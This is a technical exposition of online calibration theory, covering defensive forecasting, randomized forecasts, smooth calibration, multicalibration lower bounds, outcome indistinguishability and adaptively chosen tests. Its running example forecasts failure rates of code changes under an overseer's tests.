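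The general frameworks directly allow tests to change in response to earlier forecasts. *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* lets the tests be revealed gradually, as long as the forecaster has each round's version by the start of that round. Lee and colleagues let the adversary change the game before every round, so their bound holds even if the overseer and the adversary conspire or are the same person.

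A tester of this sort is a player in *defensive forecasting*, a method that chooses forecasts to correct past errors. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, set out a game with three players, called Reality, Skeptic and Forecaster. A round goes like this:

1. Reality announces the context.
2. Skeptic announces a stake $S_t(p)$ for every forecast $p$ that Forecaster might make. The stake must vary continuously with $p$.
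3. Forecaster announces $p_t$.
4. Reality announces the outcome $y_t$, and Skeptic's capital changes by $S_t(p_t)(y_t-p_t)$.

Skeptic's stake serves as the weight, and Skeptic's gain is the bias computed with that weight. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023), which uses a related game, points out that Skeptic does not need to plan when or how to bet. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer prove that Forecaster can keep Skeptic's capital from ever rising, even though Reality sees the forecast before choosing the outcome.

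The proof looks for a forecast at which Skeptic's stake is zero. Perdomo and Recht (2025) give the modern version in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*. It has the same three cases as the explicit rule of Gupta and colleagues and differs only in the third, where the stake is positive at 0 and negative at 1. A continuous stake can't jump past zero between two neighbouring forecasts, so Forecaster can announce the forecast where the stake is zero instead of randomizing.

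Forecaster finds the crossing by repeatedly halving the interval, and ten halvings narrow it to about a thousandth of its original length. When forecasts have many coordinates, there is no interval to halve. *Defensive Generation* (2026) instead finds a distribution over forecasts that serves the same purpose on average, in time polynomial in the number of coordinates.

Vovk and colleagues also tried the method on simulated data. Their stake at $p$ is a sum of past errors, with more weight on errors from forecasts close to $p$. On 1,000 fair coin tosses, the forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule, which roughly follows the frequency of ones so far. The forecasts fell fairly quickly during the 1,000 zeros that came next, then rose again when the zeros gave way to ones, with an odd pause around 0.5.

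### Why the stake has to be continuous

Suppose Skeptic stakes +1 on every forecast below 0.5 and −1 on all the others. If Forecaster says 0.3, Reality makes the change fail and Skeptic gains 0.7. If Forecaster says 0.5, Reality makes it succeed and Skeptic gains 0.5. Reality can make Skeptic gain whatever the forecast, because the stake jumps from +1 to −1 without passing through zero. If the stake instead fell steadily from +1 at 0.49 to −1 at 0.51, it would be zero at 0.5, and Forecaster could say 0.5 and lose nothing.

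The exact condition is a little weaker than continuity. In *Predictions as statements and decisions*, Vovk lets Skeptic announce any payoff that has an expected value of zero or less under the forecast and is *lower semicontinuous*, meaning that wherever the payoff jumps, it takes the lower value. Vovk says the result holds even if Skeptic's strategy is "disclosed in a piecemeal manner", and proves it with a version of the minimax theorem. In *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, Vovk (2007) reproduces an older proof by Leonid Levin, which is short when there are only two outcomes.

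Let $A_1$ be the set of forecasts at which Skeptic gains nothing if the outcome is 1, and $A_0$ the same for outcome 0. Forecast 1 is in $A_1$, since otherwise Skeptic would expect a profit there, and forecast 0 is in $A_0$ for the same reason. Every forecast in between is in at least one of the sets, because a payoff positive under both outcomes would have a positive expected value. Lower semicontinuity makes both sets closed. Two nonempty closed sets that cover the interval from 0 to 1 must share a point, so there is a forecast at which Skeptic gains nothing under either outcome.

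When the payoff is the stake multiplied by (outcome − forecast), the weaker condition is hardly weaker. At a forecast strictly between 0 and 1, an upward jump in the stake raises the payoff for outcome 1 and lowers it for outcome 0, so the payoffs for both outcomes can take their lower values only if the stake doesn't jump.

The continuity condition does not restrict an overseer who sets the weight from the record and the context, because such a weight is constant across all possible values of the current forecast and is therefore continuous. The condition matters for tests that use the current forecast, but Vovk shows in the 2007 paper that a tiny amount of randomization can replace it.

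### A proof in three terms

In the simplest case, the overseer announces a weight $w_t$ between 0 and 1 before each forecast, for any reason or none. Let $B_{t-1}$ be the bias so far. The forecaster says 1 if it is positive and 0 otherwise. After $T$ rounds, the bias is then at most $\sqrt T$ in size, whatever the weights and outcomes were. To see this, square the new bias:

$$B_t^2=B_{t-1}^2+2B_{t-1}\,w_t(y_t-p_t)+w_t^2(y_t-p_t)^2 .$$

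The middle term is never positive. When $B_{t-1}$ is above zero, the forecast is 1, so $y_t-p_t$ is 0 or −1. When $B_{t-1}$ is zero or below, the forecast is 0, so $y_t-p_t$ is 0 or 1. The last term is at most 1, so the square of the bias grows by at most 1 per round, and $B_T^2\le T$. Over 10,000 rounds, the absolute value of the total bias is at most 100, an average of at most 0.01 per round.

Perdomo and Recht begin their tutorial with this argument, for a weight of 1 in every round, and then show that a much tighter bound holds. The forecaster ends up repeating the previous outcome, and the total bias is never more than 1, a limit that Vovk and colleagues had already found. The limit also holds for changing weights. A positive bias can only fall in the next round, and a bias of zero or less can only rise, in each case by at most 1, so the bias stays between −1 and 1.

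A close look at the rule shows that the forecaster never uses $w_t$, only the bias from earlier rounds. So with one stake and no negative weights, the overseer could even keep the current weight secret until after the forecast. Disclosure becomes necessary once the overseer can bet in both directions, with weights from −1 to 1. The forecaster then says 1 if $w_tB_{t-1}$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and both limits still hold. Here is how that could go on the first six code changes, with an overseer who keeps changing sides:

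| Round | Announced weight | Bias so far | Forecast | Outcome | New bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 4 | −0.5 | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 5 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In round 3 the overseer decides that an earlier forecast of 1 was too confident and starts betting that the forecasts are too high. The forecaster knows that this bet (−1) is coming and forecasts 0, so the bet can't win. If the overseer could pick a side after seeing the forecast, an adversary who also chose the outcome after seeing it could make the bet win every time. Any forecast is at least 0.5 away from one of the two outcomes, so the bias would grow by at least 0.5 per round, to at least 5,000 over 10,000 rounds.

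### The bets that nobody made

Suppose every code change fails, and the overseer happens to alternate between weights of +1 and −1. In round 1 the bias is zero, so the forecaster says 0, and the bias rises to 1. In round 2 the weight is −1, so the forecaster says 0 again, and the bias falls back to 0. This cycle repeats, so after 10,000 failures in a row the forecaster still gives each new change a 0% chance of failing, and the bias has never gone above 1.

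The theorem holds in this example even though the forecasts are as bad as possible. Scored with a constant weight of +1, these forecasts would have a bias of 10,000, but if the overseer had actually used that weight, the forecaster would have made different forecasts. The guarantee covers only the sequence of weights the overseer actually used. Scoring the same forecasts with other weights afterward means choosing a test once the outcomes are known.

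Testers in game-theoretic probability follow a similar rule. According to *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis*, anyone who makes several bets against the same forecaster must report the combined result, not just the winners. Suppose a tester makes twenty bets with one unit of capital each, and one grows to twenty units while the others lose everything. The tester ends with the twenty units they started with, a multiple of 1, which is no evidence against the forecaster.

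An overseer who cares about the constant weight should therefore run it alongside the alternating one from the start. With $k$ stakes, the forecaster multiplies each announced weight by the bias so far on that stake, adds up the products, and says 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. In the example, the forecaster says 0 in the first two rounds. From round 3 onward, it says 1 and is right every time.

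The algebra from the single stake carries over, with the sum of the squared running totals growing by at most $k$ per round. Perdomo and Recht prove a general version, which here keeps every running total within $\sqrt{kT}$, or 141 for two stakes over 10,000 rounds. With two stakes, unlike one, no forecaster can guarantee slower growth than the square root of $T$. Each round, the tester can choose the two weights so that their products with the running totals cancel, with the larger weight at full size, and the adversary can then pick an outcome at least 0.5 away from the forecast. The sum of squares then grows by at least 1/4 per round, so after 10,000 rounds at least one total has reached 35 in absolute value, whatever the forecaster does.

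For $k = 1{,}000$ stakes and $T = 10{,}000$ rounds, the simpler method's bound of $\sqrt{kT}$ is 3,162, while the logarithmic bound of Lee and colleagues is about 1,100. The simpler method has the better bound up to about 80 stakes. With either method, the overseer can change every weight in every round, but the forecaster has to keep a running total for each stake.

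## May a test depend on the current forecast or on the forecaster's code?

A test's weight may depend on the current forecast if the adversary chooses the outcome without seeing the drawn forecast. If the adversary sees it first, the weight must vary continuously with the forecast. A test may also depend on the forecaster's code, but the theorems that allow this assume outcomes that don't depend on the forecaster, and they may require the forecaster to be enormous.

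### Two tests that defeat every deterministic forecaster

Oakes and Dawid showed in 1985 that no deterministic forecaster can guarantee calibration. Foster and Hart (2018) give a short version of the argument in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*. In it, the adversary from the first section can always compute a deterministic forecaster's next forecast, and makes the outcome 1 if that forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise.

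Now take two tests. "Low" has weight 1 when the forecast is below one half, and "high" has weight 1 on all other rounds. A forecast $p$ below one half adds $1-p$ to the bias on "low", which is more than 1/2. A forecast of one half or more adds $-p$ to the bias on "high", which is −1/2 or less. Nothing ever pulls either bias back toward zero, so after $T$ rounds

$$|B(\text{low})|+|B(\text{high})|\ \ge\ \frac{T}{2},$$

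and at least one of the two biases is $T/4$ or more in size. Over 10,000 rounds that is 2,500, an average of 0.25 per round, and playing longer doesn't reduce the average.

A forecaster can come close to this limit by alternating between 0.49 and 0.5, which gives biases of +2,550 and −2,500. The forecaster from the last section that repeats the previous outcome does much worse. Its forecasts go 0, 1, 0, 1 while the outcomes go 1, 0, 1, 0, so every forecast is off by 1, the largest possible error. Its overall bias is zero, as guaranteed, but its bias is +5,000 on "low" and −5,000 on "high".

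Both tests are simple rules that an overseer could write down before play. Listing them doesn't help the forecaster here, because the adversary reacts to the same number that sets the weight.

### Hiding the draw

Randomizing prevents the adversary from choosing the outcome in response to the exact forecast. Suppose the forecaster announces that it will forecast 0.49 or 0.50 with equal probability, and the adversary fixes the outcome before the number is drawn. The bias on whichever test the draw selects then rises by about 0.5 if the outcome is 1 and falls by about 0.5 if it is 0. The adversary can push both biases up on average, or both down, but can't push "low" up and "high" down together. If the bias on "low" is already positive and the bias on "high" equally negative, either outcome moves one of them toward zero, on average, about as much as it moves the other away. If both biases drift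 in the same direction, the forecaster can correct them by forecasting higher or lower.

Foster and Vohra's 1998 theorem avoids the counterexample this way, and so does the no-regret algorithm for listed tests. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra (2003), in *Calibration with Many Checking Rules*, extend the approach to infinite lists. Their overseer may choose any countable collection of subsequences of rounds, such as the odd rounds or the rounds on which a certain outcome occurs, and may divide the forecasts between 0 and 1 into countably many ranges. They construct a forecasting scheme whose long-run average forecast matches the long-run frequency of the outcome for every combination of subsequence and range. The ranges could be "below one half" and "one half or more", so a scheme that guarantees this match against an adversary has to randomize.

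The protection disappears if a test's weight can depend on the announced distribution. To see why, run the counterexample again on the mean of that distribution, $\mu_t$. The rules of the game let the adversary see the announced odds, so the adversary makes the outcome 1 when $\mu_t$ is below one half and 0 otherwise. One test, "low odds", has weight 1 when $\mu_t$ is below one half, and the other, "high odds", has weight 1 the rest of the time. These weights are fixed before the draw, so a round adds $y_t-\mu_t$ on average to the bias of the test that is active. That is more than 1/2 for "low odds" and at most −1/2 for "high odds". Therefore

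$$\mathbb{E}[B(\text{low odds})]-\mathbb{E}[B(\text{high odds})]\ \ge\ \frac{T}{2},$$

and one of the two expected biases is again at least $T/4$ in size. Luck in the draws hardly matters. Over 10,000 rounds, it changes the difference between the two biases by a standard deviation of at most 50, so in nearly every run one of them will be larger than 2,400.

The adversary may know the distribution $\mu_t$ from which the forecast is drawn, but not the drawn forecast itself. A test with jumps may depend on the drawn forecast but not on $\mu_t$. A weight that varies continuously with $\mu_t$ is allowed, because the forecaster can then announce a single number with certainty, using the root-finding argument from the last section to find it.

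### When the forecast leaks

Foster and Hart call a forecast *leaky* if whoever determines the outcome learns the drawn forecast first. Many useful forecasts are leaky, since people act on them. A leaky forecast can be impossible to get right even when nobody is trying to defeat the forecaster. Suppose a company skips human review for every code change with a forecast below 5%, and that, hypothetically, 10% of unreviewed changes fail and 2% of reviewed ones do. Then no forecast can be right, because any number below 5% leads to a failure rate of 10% and any number from 5% upward leads to one of 2%. Randomizing doesn't help, because the company acts on the drawn number. If 10,000 changes are split into those with forecasts below 5% and the rest, the expected bias in at least one group must reach about 190.

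Foster and Hart avoid this problem by changing the tests. Ordinary calibration evaluates days with a forecast 29.99% chance of rain separately from days with a forecast 30.01% chance, so tiny changes to the forecasts can ruin a good score, as they did for the constant forecast of 0.4 in the first section.

*Smooth calibration* pools nearby forecasts before comparing them with the outcomes. A smoothing function $\Lambda(p',p)$ sets how much a round with forecast $p'$ counts when the overseer assesses forecast $p$. It might be 1 when the two are equal and fall in a straight line to 0 as they move apart. The smoothed score is

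$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left|\frac{\sum_s \Lambda(p_s,p_t)\,(y_s-p_s)}{\sum_s \Lambda(p_s,p_t)}\right| .$$

With a $\Lambda$ that is 1 for identical forecasts and 0 for all others, this is the ordinary calibration error per round.

Foster and Hart prove that for every $\varepsilon$ and every limit on the steepness of $\Lambda$, some deterministic procedure eventually keeps the score below $\varepsilon$, even if the adversary sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. The procedure needs to use only a fixed number of recent rounds, and it can take all its forecasts from a finite grid. Against the adversary in the counterexample, a forecaster could forecast 50.01% on odd days and 49.99% on even days. It would then rain on exactly the even days, so half the days would be rainy, as forecast.

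If the tests are smooth, a forecaster that randomizes between neighbouring forecasts can also tolerate an adversary who sees the drawn forecast before choosing the outcome. Suppose that forecasts are multiples of $1/m$ and that each test's weight changes by at most $L$ times the change in the forecast. The explicit rule for listed tests randomizes only when the combined test is positive at one forecast and negative at the next. Since the combined test changes by at most $L/m$ between them, it must be within $L/m$ of zero at both. The combined gain in that round is therefore at most $L/m$, whichever forecast is drawn and whatever the adversary does after seeing it. With forecasts in hundredths, this bound is 0.01 when $L=1$, but when $L=100$ it is 1, which is trivial.

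This table shows when some forecaster can guarantee a small average bias:

| The test's weight depends on | Adversary knows only the odds | Adversary knows the drawn forecast |
|---|---|---|
| the record and the context | yes | yes |
| the forecast, continuously | yes | yes |
| the forecast, with jumps | yes, by randomizing | no |
| the announced odds, with jumps | no | no |

Smoothing doesn't solve the problem for the company that skips reviews when the forecast is below 5%. The forecaster could give 4.9% to three changes in every eight and 5.1% to the other five. If the changes failed 5% of the time overall, the forecasts would be smoothly calibrated, even if the unreviewed changes failed 10% of the time, about twice as often as forecast. Only a test that jumps or is very steep near 5% would reveal this.

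A gradual policy works much better. Suppose higher scores get more careful review, so that the failure rate falls steadily from 30% at a forecast of 0 to 5% at a forecast of 1. A forecast of 24% then leads to a failure rate of 24%. Foster and Hart show that when outcomes react continuously to forecasts, a forecaster who is smoothly calibrated despite leaks must spend most rounds near such self-fulfilling values. If the forecast is a single probability, repeatedly halving an interval will find such a value. They note that for forecasts with many coordinates, the task includes finding fixed points of arbitrary continuous functions. This problem is linked to the complexity class PPAD, and nobody knows a generally fast algorithm for it.

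### What forecast-dependent tests cost

If the draw stays hidden, a forecast-dependent test counts as one test on the list, like any other. Its dependence on the forecast matters only for how fast total calibration error, which adds up the biases at all forecast values, must grow.

The usual rate is $T^{2/3}$, which comes from a trade-off between rounding error and chance. Suppose a forecaster knows the true chance of every outcome and rounds it to a multiple of $1/m$. Rounding adds at most about $T/m$ to the error. Each of the $m$ forecast values comes up about $T/m$ times, and chance leaves a gap of around $\sqrt{T/m}$ between forecasts and outcomes at each value. These gaps add up to $\sqrt{mT}$. The two parts both equal $T^{2/3}$ when $m=T^{1/3}$. For a million rounds, this means 100 forecast values and an error of order 10,000, or 0.01 per round.

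A forecaster can sometimes lower its ordinary calibration error by reporting something other than the true chance. If too many of the changes scored at 0.40 have failed so far, the forecaster can give 0.40 to a few changes whose true chance is 0.39. Those forecasts are slightly too high, which helps offset the earlier excess of failures. In 2025, Dagan and colleagues proved that a forecaster can achieve an error rate better than $T^{2/3}$, with an exponent smaller than 2/3 by an extremely small amount.

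*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* proves that three forecast-dependent groups are enough to rule out any such improvement. The contexts $x$ cycle through a grid of about $T^{1/3}$ values between 1/4 and 3/4, and each outcome is a coin toss that comes up 1 with probability $x$. The context therefore tells the forecaster the exact chance. For a small margin $\eta$, the groups are

- overshoots, where the forecast is at least $x+\eta$,
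- undershoots, where it is at most $x-\eta$,
- honest rounds, where it is within $\eta$ of $x$.

Every round belongs to exactly one group. For a million rounds, the grid spacing is 0.01, which leaves 51 contexts, each occurring about 19,600 times. We set $\eta=0.001$.

Suppose first that the forecaster overshoots or undershoots on half of the rounds. Each overshoot is too high by at least 0.001 on average, and each undershoot is too low by at least that much. Overshoots and undershoots are counted in separate groups, so their errors can't cancel. The expected errors of the two groups therefore add up to at least 500, and one of them is at least 250.

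If the forecaster is honest instead, the gaps come from chance. The honest bands around different contexts don't overlap, so no forecast value in this group can mix two contexts, and the chance gaps at different contexts can't cancel. These gaps are typically about 53 at each context, or about 2,700 in all. Shifting the forecasts within the margin could offset at most 1,000 of this total.

A forecaster might switch in and out of honesty, for instance by leaving the honest band whenever the running total at some context returns to zero. The paper handles this case with a result about betting on fair games. If the forecaster is honest on at least a constant fraction of a context's $n$ rounds, on average, then the expected size of the leftover gap is still of order $\sqrt n$, however the forecaster picks the rounds. Since $\eta$ is proportional to $\sqrt{m/T}$, the errors from frequent deviations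 and from honesty both grow like $\sqrt{mT}$, which is $T^{2/3}$.

The outcomes in this construction are independent coin tosses that do not depend on the forecaster, so the extra error comes from the tests, not from an adversary's choice of outcomes.

As of January 2026, these were the best known rates for total error, leaving out constants and, for multicalibration, logarithms of $T$:

| Tests | Some forecaster achieves | No forecaster can beat |
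|---|---|---|
| calibration without groups | $T^{2/3-\varepsilon}$ for some tiny $\varepsilon$ | $T^{0.54389}$ |
| a fixed number of groups that use only the context | same rate as without groups | same rate as without groups |
| about $\log^3 T$ groups that use only the context | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| groups that also use the forecast | $T^{2/3}\sqrt{\log\lvert G\rvert}$ | $T^{2/3}$, even with three groups |

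With a few context-only groups, the forecaster can run a separate copy of a calibration algorithm for each combination of groups. Three overlapping groups need at most eight copies, and the context determines which copy handles the new case. If membership depends on the forecast, the forecaster can't tell which copy to use until the forecast exists. The method also needs much more computation as the list grows, because each added group doubles the maximum number of copies.

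A longer list of context-only groups brings the unavoidable error back to $T^{2/3}$. The paper builds one from Walsh functions, patterns of +1 and −1 across the grid of contexts. To keep its errors on these groups small, a forecaster must forecast close to the true probabilities, even though no test depends on the forecast. It must then use many different forecast values, and randomness in the outcomes leaves a gap between the forecast and the observed frequency at each value.

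Allowing tests to depend on the forecast therefore increases calibration error, but it is hard to say by how much. Compared with $T^{2/3-\varepsilon}$, the increase is negligible in practice. If the true rate without groups turns out to be near $T^{0.544}$, the error over a million rounds would be roughly 1,800 without groups and 10,000 with forecast-dependent tests.

### Tests that read the code

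In the online game, every forecaster can be defeated if the tests may use its code. Anyone with the code and the record can work out the announced odds. Before play, an overseer could therefore write the rule "run the forecaster's code, and give weight 1 if the mean of the odds is below one half", along with a matching rule for one half and above. These are the "low odds" and "high odds" tests again. Writing them before play doesn't protect the forecaster, because they refer to whichever forecaster is chosen later.

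Dwork and colleagues get a positive result for outcome indistinguishability by assuming that each case has a true chance $p^*$ that doesn't depend on the forecaster. Cases come from an unknown but fixed distribution, and the forecaster is a fixed function from cases to probabilities. The four levels of access from the first section are called no access (cases and outcomes only), sample access (also each case's forecast), oracle access (also forecasts for any other cases the distinguisher queries) and code access (the forecaster's whole program).

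A distinguisher with code access is still a fixed rule, a function $A(x,y,\text{code})$ that takes the forecaster's code as an input. For a forecaster that makes predictions about code changes, one such rule might be: "Run the forecaster on this change, then again with the author switched from AI to human. If the forecast drops by more than 0.1, output the outcome. Otherwise output 0." Somebody could write this rule before any forecaster existed. The rule stays the same even though the changes it picks out depend on the forecaster, and the guarantee covers it if it belongs to the chosen class.

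Dwork and colleagues consider an examiner who studies the forecaster before devising a test. The examiner may query the forecaster for as long as they like, but must then give up access and keep only $t$ bits of notes. When a case arrives, the examiner sees its forecast and can consult the notes. Since there are only $2^t$ possible sets of notes, the designer can replace each distinguisher with $2^t$ versions, each with a different set of notes written into it. A forecaster that passes all of them also passes the examiner's test, whatever the examiner found. With 20 bits of notes, each distinguisher becomes about a million, but the amount of data needed to check them all grows only with the logarithm of their number. For 1,000 original distinguishers and a 1% chance of error, the notes slightly more than double the data needed.

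This trick doesn't work if the test can choose new queries to the forecaster based on the current case. Oracle access is stronger than sample access because it allows such queries.

### How to build a forecaster that its own examiners can read

The construction seems circular at first. The forecaster has to correct errors that the distinguishers find, but the distinguishers need the finished forecaster before they can look for errors. Dwork and colleagues give them drafts instead:

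1. Start with a forecast of 1/2 for every case.
2. Let every distinguisher examine the current draft. If none can tell real from simulated outcomes with an advantage above $\varepsilon$, stop.
3. Otherwise, take a distinguisher that succeeded with advantage $\Delta$, counted as negative if it outputs 1 more often on simulated outcomes. Add $\frac{\Delta}{2}\big(A(x,1)-A(x,0)\big)$ to the forecast for each case $x$, and keep the result between 0 and 1.
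4. Go back to step 2 with the new draft.

Suppose half of all code changes are AI-written and fail 60% of the time, while the rest are human-written and fail 20% of the time. Let $\varepsilon$ be 0.1, and let the first draft forecast a 0.5 chance of failure for every change. The distinguisher "human-written and fails" then has an advantage of ½ × (0.2 − 0.5) = −0.15, so the forecast for human-written changes drops by 0.075 to 0.425. The advantage is now −0.11, and a second update lowers the forecast to about 0.37. This brings the advantage to −0.08, which is within $\varepsilon$, so the process stops. The forecast for AI-written changes stays at 0.5 throughout because the advantage there is only 0.05. With this $\varepsilon$, the final forecasts are still about 0.17 too high for human-written changes and 0.1 too low for AI-written ones.

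Each update reduces the average squared distance between the forecasts and the true chances by at least $\tfrac34\varepsilon^2$. The distance starts at no more than 1/4, so there can be at most $1/(3\varepsilon^2)$ updates, or 33 for $\varepsilon=0.1$. This bound holds even though the distinguishers see a different draft each time, because every update moves the forecasts toward the same true chances. If outcomes depended on the drafts, the true chances could change between updates, and the reductions might not accumulate.

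The trouble is the forecaster's size, which Dwork and colleagues measure by the number of logic gates in a circuit that computes the forecasts. Every update builds copies of the successful distinguisher into the new draft. With sample access, each update adds a fixed amount, so 33 updates with distinguishers of size $s$ give a forecaster of size about $100s$. With oracle access, each copy of the distinguisher also contains a copy of the previous draft for every query it makes, so with $q$ queries the draft grows by a factor of about $2q+1$ per update. With ten queries and 33 updates, the bound is around $10^{43}$ times the original size.

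At least some of this growth appears unavoidable. Dwork and colleagues build a problem in levels, where each level involves counting larger *cliques* in a network, which are sets of points that are all linked to one another. The distinguisher for one level checks the forecaster's answers by querying it about slightly smaller cliques, so the distinguisher never has to do the hard counting. Every distinguisher runs quickly, yet a forecaster that passes them all must be able to solve the hardest level. If counting large cliques is as slow as computer scientists believe, the forecaster's running time must grow exponentially in $1/\varepsilon$. Dwork and colleagues find that query access supports much stronger tests than a list of past forecasts for the same computing effort, which gives auditors a good reason to request it.

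When the distinguishers can read the forecaster's code, the size the forecaster needs depends on how much of the code they use. If the distinguishers' size grows only like the square root of the code's length, a forecaster of size around $s/\varepsilon^4$ is enough. If it grows like a fixed power of the code's length, the bound is $d^{\,2^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}}$, where $d$ is the number of bits that describe a case. This bound is doubly exponential in $1/\varepsilon^2$, but it still doesn't depend on how complicated the true chances are.

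### Distinguishers larger than the forecaster

A distinguisher that reads all of the forecaster's code has to be larger than the forecaster. This looks like a serious obstacle because the standard theorem, which Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan proved in 2009, covers only distinguishers smaller than the forecaster. For any size $s$, it gives a forecaster of size about $s/\varepsilon^2$ that passes all distinguishers of size up to $s$.

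Trevisan and colleagues also gave reasons to think this had to be so. For any size of forecaster, there is a yes-or-no function, only somewhat more complex than that size allows, that no forecaster of that size can predict even roughly. The function itself then serves as a distinguisher, since computing it shows whether each outcome matches the correct answer.

Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Supersimulators*, notice that this argument chooses the size before the function, and they reverse the order. They prove that for any fixed power $k$ and any target function, there is a size $s$ at which some forecaster of size $s$ passes all distinguishers of size up to $s^k$. The size depends on the target, but the same upper bound holds for all targets. They trace the result to the code-access construction of Dwork and colleagues, where no one had pointed it out.

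The proof uses the same drafts as before, but the class of distinguishers grows with the draft. It first fixes a growth rule $G$, then tests each draft of size $s$ against every distinguisher of size up to $G(s)$. A draft that passes is the required forecaster. If a draft fails, an update reduces the squared distance by about $\tfrac34\varepsilon^2$ and produces a larger draft, which is tested against a larger class. At most $1/(3\varepsilon^2)$ drafts can fail, so one eventually passes. Which one passes depends on the target, so it can't be known in advance.

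If the distinguishers only have to be twice as large as the forecaster, each update roughly triples the draft's size. With $\varepsilon=0.25$ there are at most five updates, and the forecaster is at most 243 times its starting size. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ there may be 33, and the limit is about $5.6\times10^{15}$ times the starting size. For distinguishers of size $s^{100}$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, Dwork and Tankala give an upper limit of $n^{10^{300}}$ for cases described by $n$ bits. This is a polynomial in $n$, as the theorem guarantees, but nobody could build a circuit that large. These are all upper limits, and some targets might need only a few updates.

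A distinguisher slightly larger than the forecaster can contain the whole forecaster, compute its forecast, and apply any simple test that depends on that forecast, so these tests need not be listed separately. Dwork and Tankala point out that a forecaster that passes all such distinguishers is therefore approximately calibrated once its forecasts are rounded, and is also multicalibrated if the distinguishers are allowed to be a bit larger still.

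Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability*, state the result without reference to size. Their growth rule assigns a family of distinguishers to every possible forecaster $h$, and different forecasters may get entirely different families. For every such rule and every target, some forecaster passes the family assigned to it. Because the rule fixes the families in advance, a family can include tests built around its forecaster's own code. The guarantee does not cover an overseer who waits for the finished forecaster and then uses tests outside its assigned family. If the true outcomes follow a fixed function and the overseer learns that function, a test that checks each outcome against it will expose any forecaster that is often unsure or wrong.

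## What happens when a test is devised after the record is seen?

The guarantee still holds if an overseer reads the finished record and picks the worst test from the original list. But if the overseer writes a new test to fit the record, even perfect forecasts can fail it badly. Between these extremes, how much the guarantee weakens depends on how much the overseer learned from the record before writing the test.

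### Picking the worst test on the list

The bound for listed tests covers the worst test in each run, so it holds however the overseer chooses from the list, whether by studying the outcomes, running a search program, or asking a critic of the forecaster. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) make the same point about samples of data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. If a sample is large enough for every function in a class of bounded complexity, it doesn't matter how an analyst chooses among them.

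If a weaker theorem bounded only the expected bias on each test separately, choosing a test after play would not be safe. For example, a forecaster could pick one of the 1,000 tests at random in each run and make the average bias 0.5 on that test and zero on the rest. Each test would have an expected bias of 0.0005, but an overseer who picks the most biased test after play would find a bias of 0.5 every time.

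Finding the worst test can take a lot of computing, though, because the tests for multicalibration combine every group with every pattern of plus and minus signs across the forecast values. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) studies this problem for a fixed predictor and independent samples. It assumes access to a program that quickly finds the group that best fits any set of weights. Measuring the error accurately takes $2^m$ runs of that program for a predictor with $m$ forecast values, or $2^{101}$ runs if the forecasts are whole percentage points. With about 400 runs, the estimate could be off by a factor of ten. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, no fast method can estimate the error to within an arbitrarily small percentage for every class of groups. For some classes, learning a multicalibrated predictor is therefore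 easier than measuring the error of a given one.

### Tests written to fit the outcomes

Suppose each of $T = 10{,}000$ code changes independently has a 0.5 chance of failing, and the forecaster says 0.5 every time. After seeing the outcomes, the overseer writes a test with weight 1 on the changes that failed and 0 on the others. About 5,000 changes failed, and each adds 0.5 to the bias, so the total is about $T/4$, or 2,500, even though every forecast was correct.

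When outcomes are uncertain, a test devised after the record is seen can show bias even in correct forecasts. If every change has a true 5% chance of failing and the forecaster says so, a test that picks out only the changes that failed has an expected bias of 0.05 × 0.95 per round, or 475 over 10,000 rounds, so failing such a test is not by itself evidence of error.

Banning tests that mention outcomes doesn't help. Every change has an identifier, so the overseer can list the identifiers of the changes that failed and give weight 1 to anything on that list. Formally, the list defines a group that depends only on the context. Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues (2011), in *Complexity-Based Approach to Calibration with Checking Rules*, see no hope of passing completely arbitrary tests, because a test "can be tailored to the particular sequence presented".

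A sensible-looking search can go wrong in the same way as a list of identifiers, though less obviously. Suppose the overseer knows 100 facts about every change, such as whether its author submitted it before noon. Each fact splits the changes about evenly and is unrelated to failure. For each fact, the overseer checks whether the forecasts ran lower on changes with that feature or without it, and by chance one side comes out slightly ahead. The overseer then combines the facts by majority vote, giving a change weight +1 if most of its facts point toward failure and −1 if most point away.

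With fair coins and forecasts of 0.5, the average bias on this test will be about 0.032, or 320 in total. If the test had been fixed in advance, the average bias would have a standard deviation of 0.005, so perfect forecasts appear to fail by more than six standard deviations. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2024) reports an analysis with the same structure, in which 400 correlations are followed by one question that depends on all of them. Without any protection, the answer to the last question is far from the truth.

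### What a hundred answers cost

The voting test depended on 100 yes-or-no answers about the record, so the overseer could have ended up with at most $2^{100}$ different tests. The limit is the same if each question depends on the earlier answers, because the possible investigations form a tree that splits in two at every answer, with one final test at the end of each branch. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues use this count for data samples. After $k$ bits of earlier results, an analyst can be in at most $2^k$ situations, and the sum of the chances of error in each situation bounds the total chance of error.

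The middle column below shows the $\sqrt{\ln N/T}$ rule's values for 10,000 rounds, with $N=2^k$. The last column shows the average bias the voting trick produces against correct forecasts of 0.5.

| Yes-or-no answers | $\sqrt{\ln N/T}$ | Bias on the voting test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.026 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 0.083 | 0.032 |
| 1,000 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.83 | 0.29 |

An overseer with 10,000 answers could have read every outcome. The rule then gives a bound of 0.83, which is useless because forecasts of 0.5 can't have an average bias above 0.5 on any test. The voting bias also grows roughly like $\sqrt{k/T}$, so crude counting isn't the only reason the bound is so large. *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) notes that various simple adaptive questions produce errors of this order.

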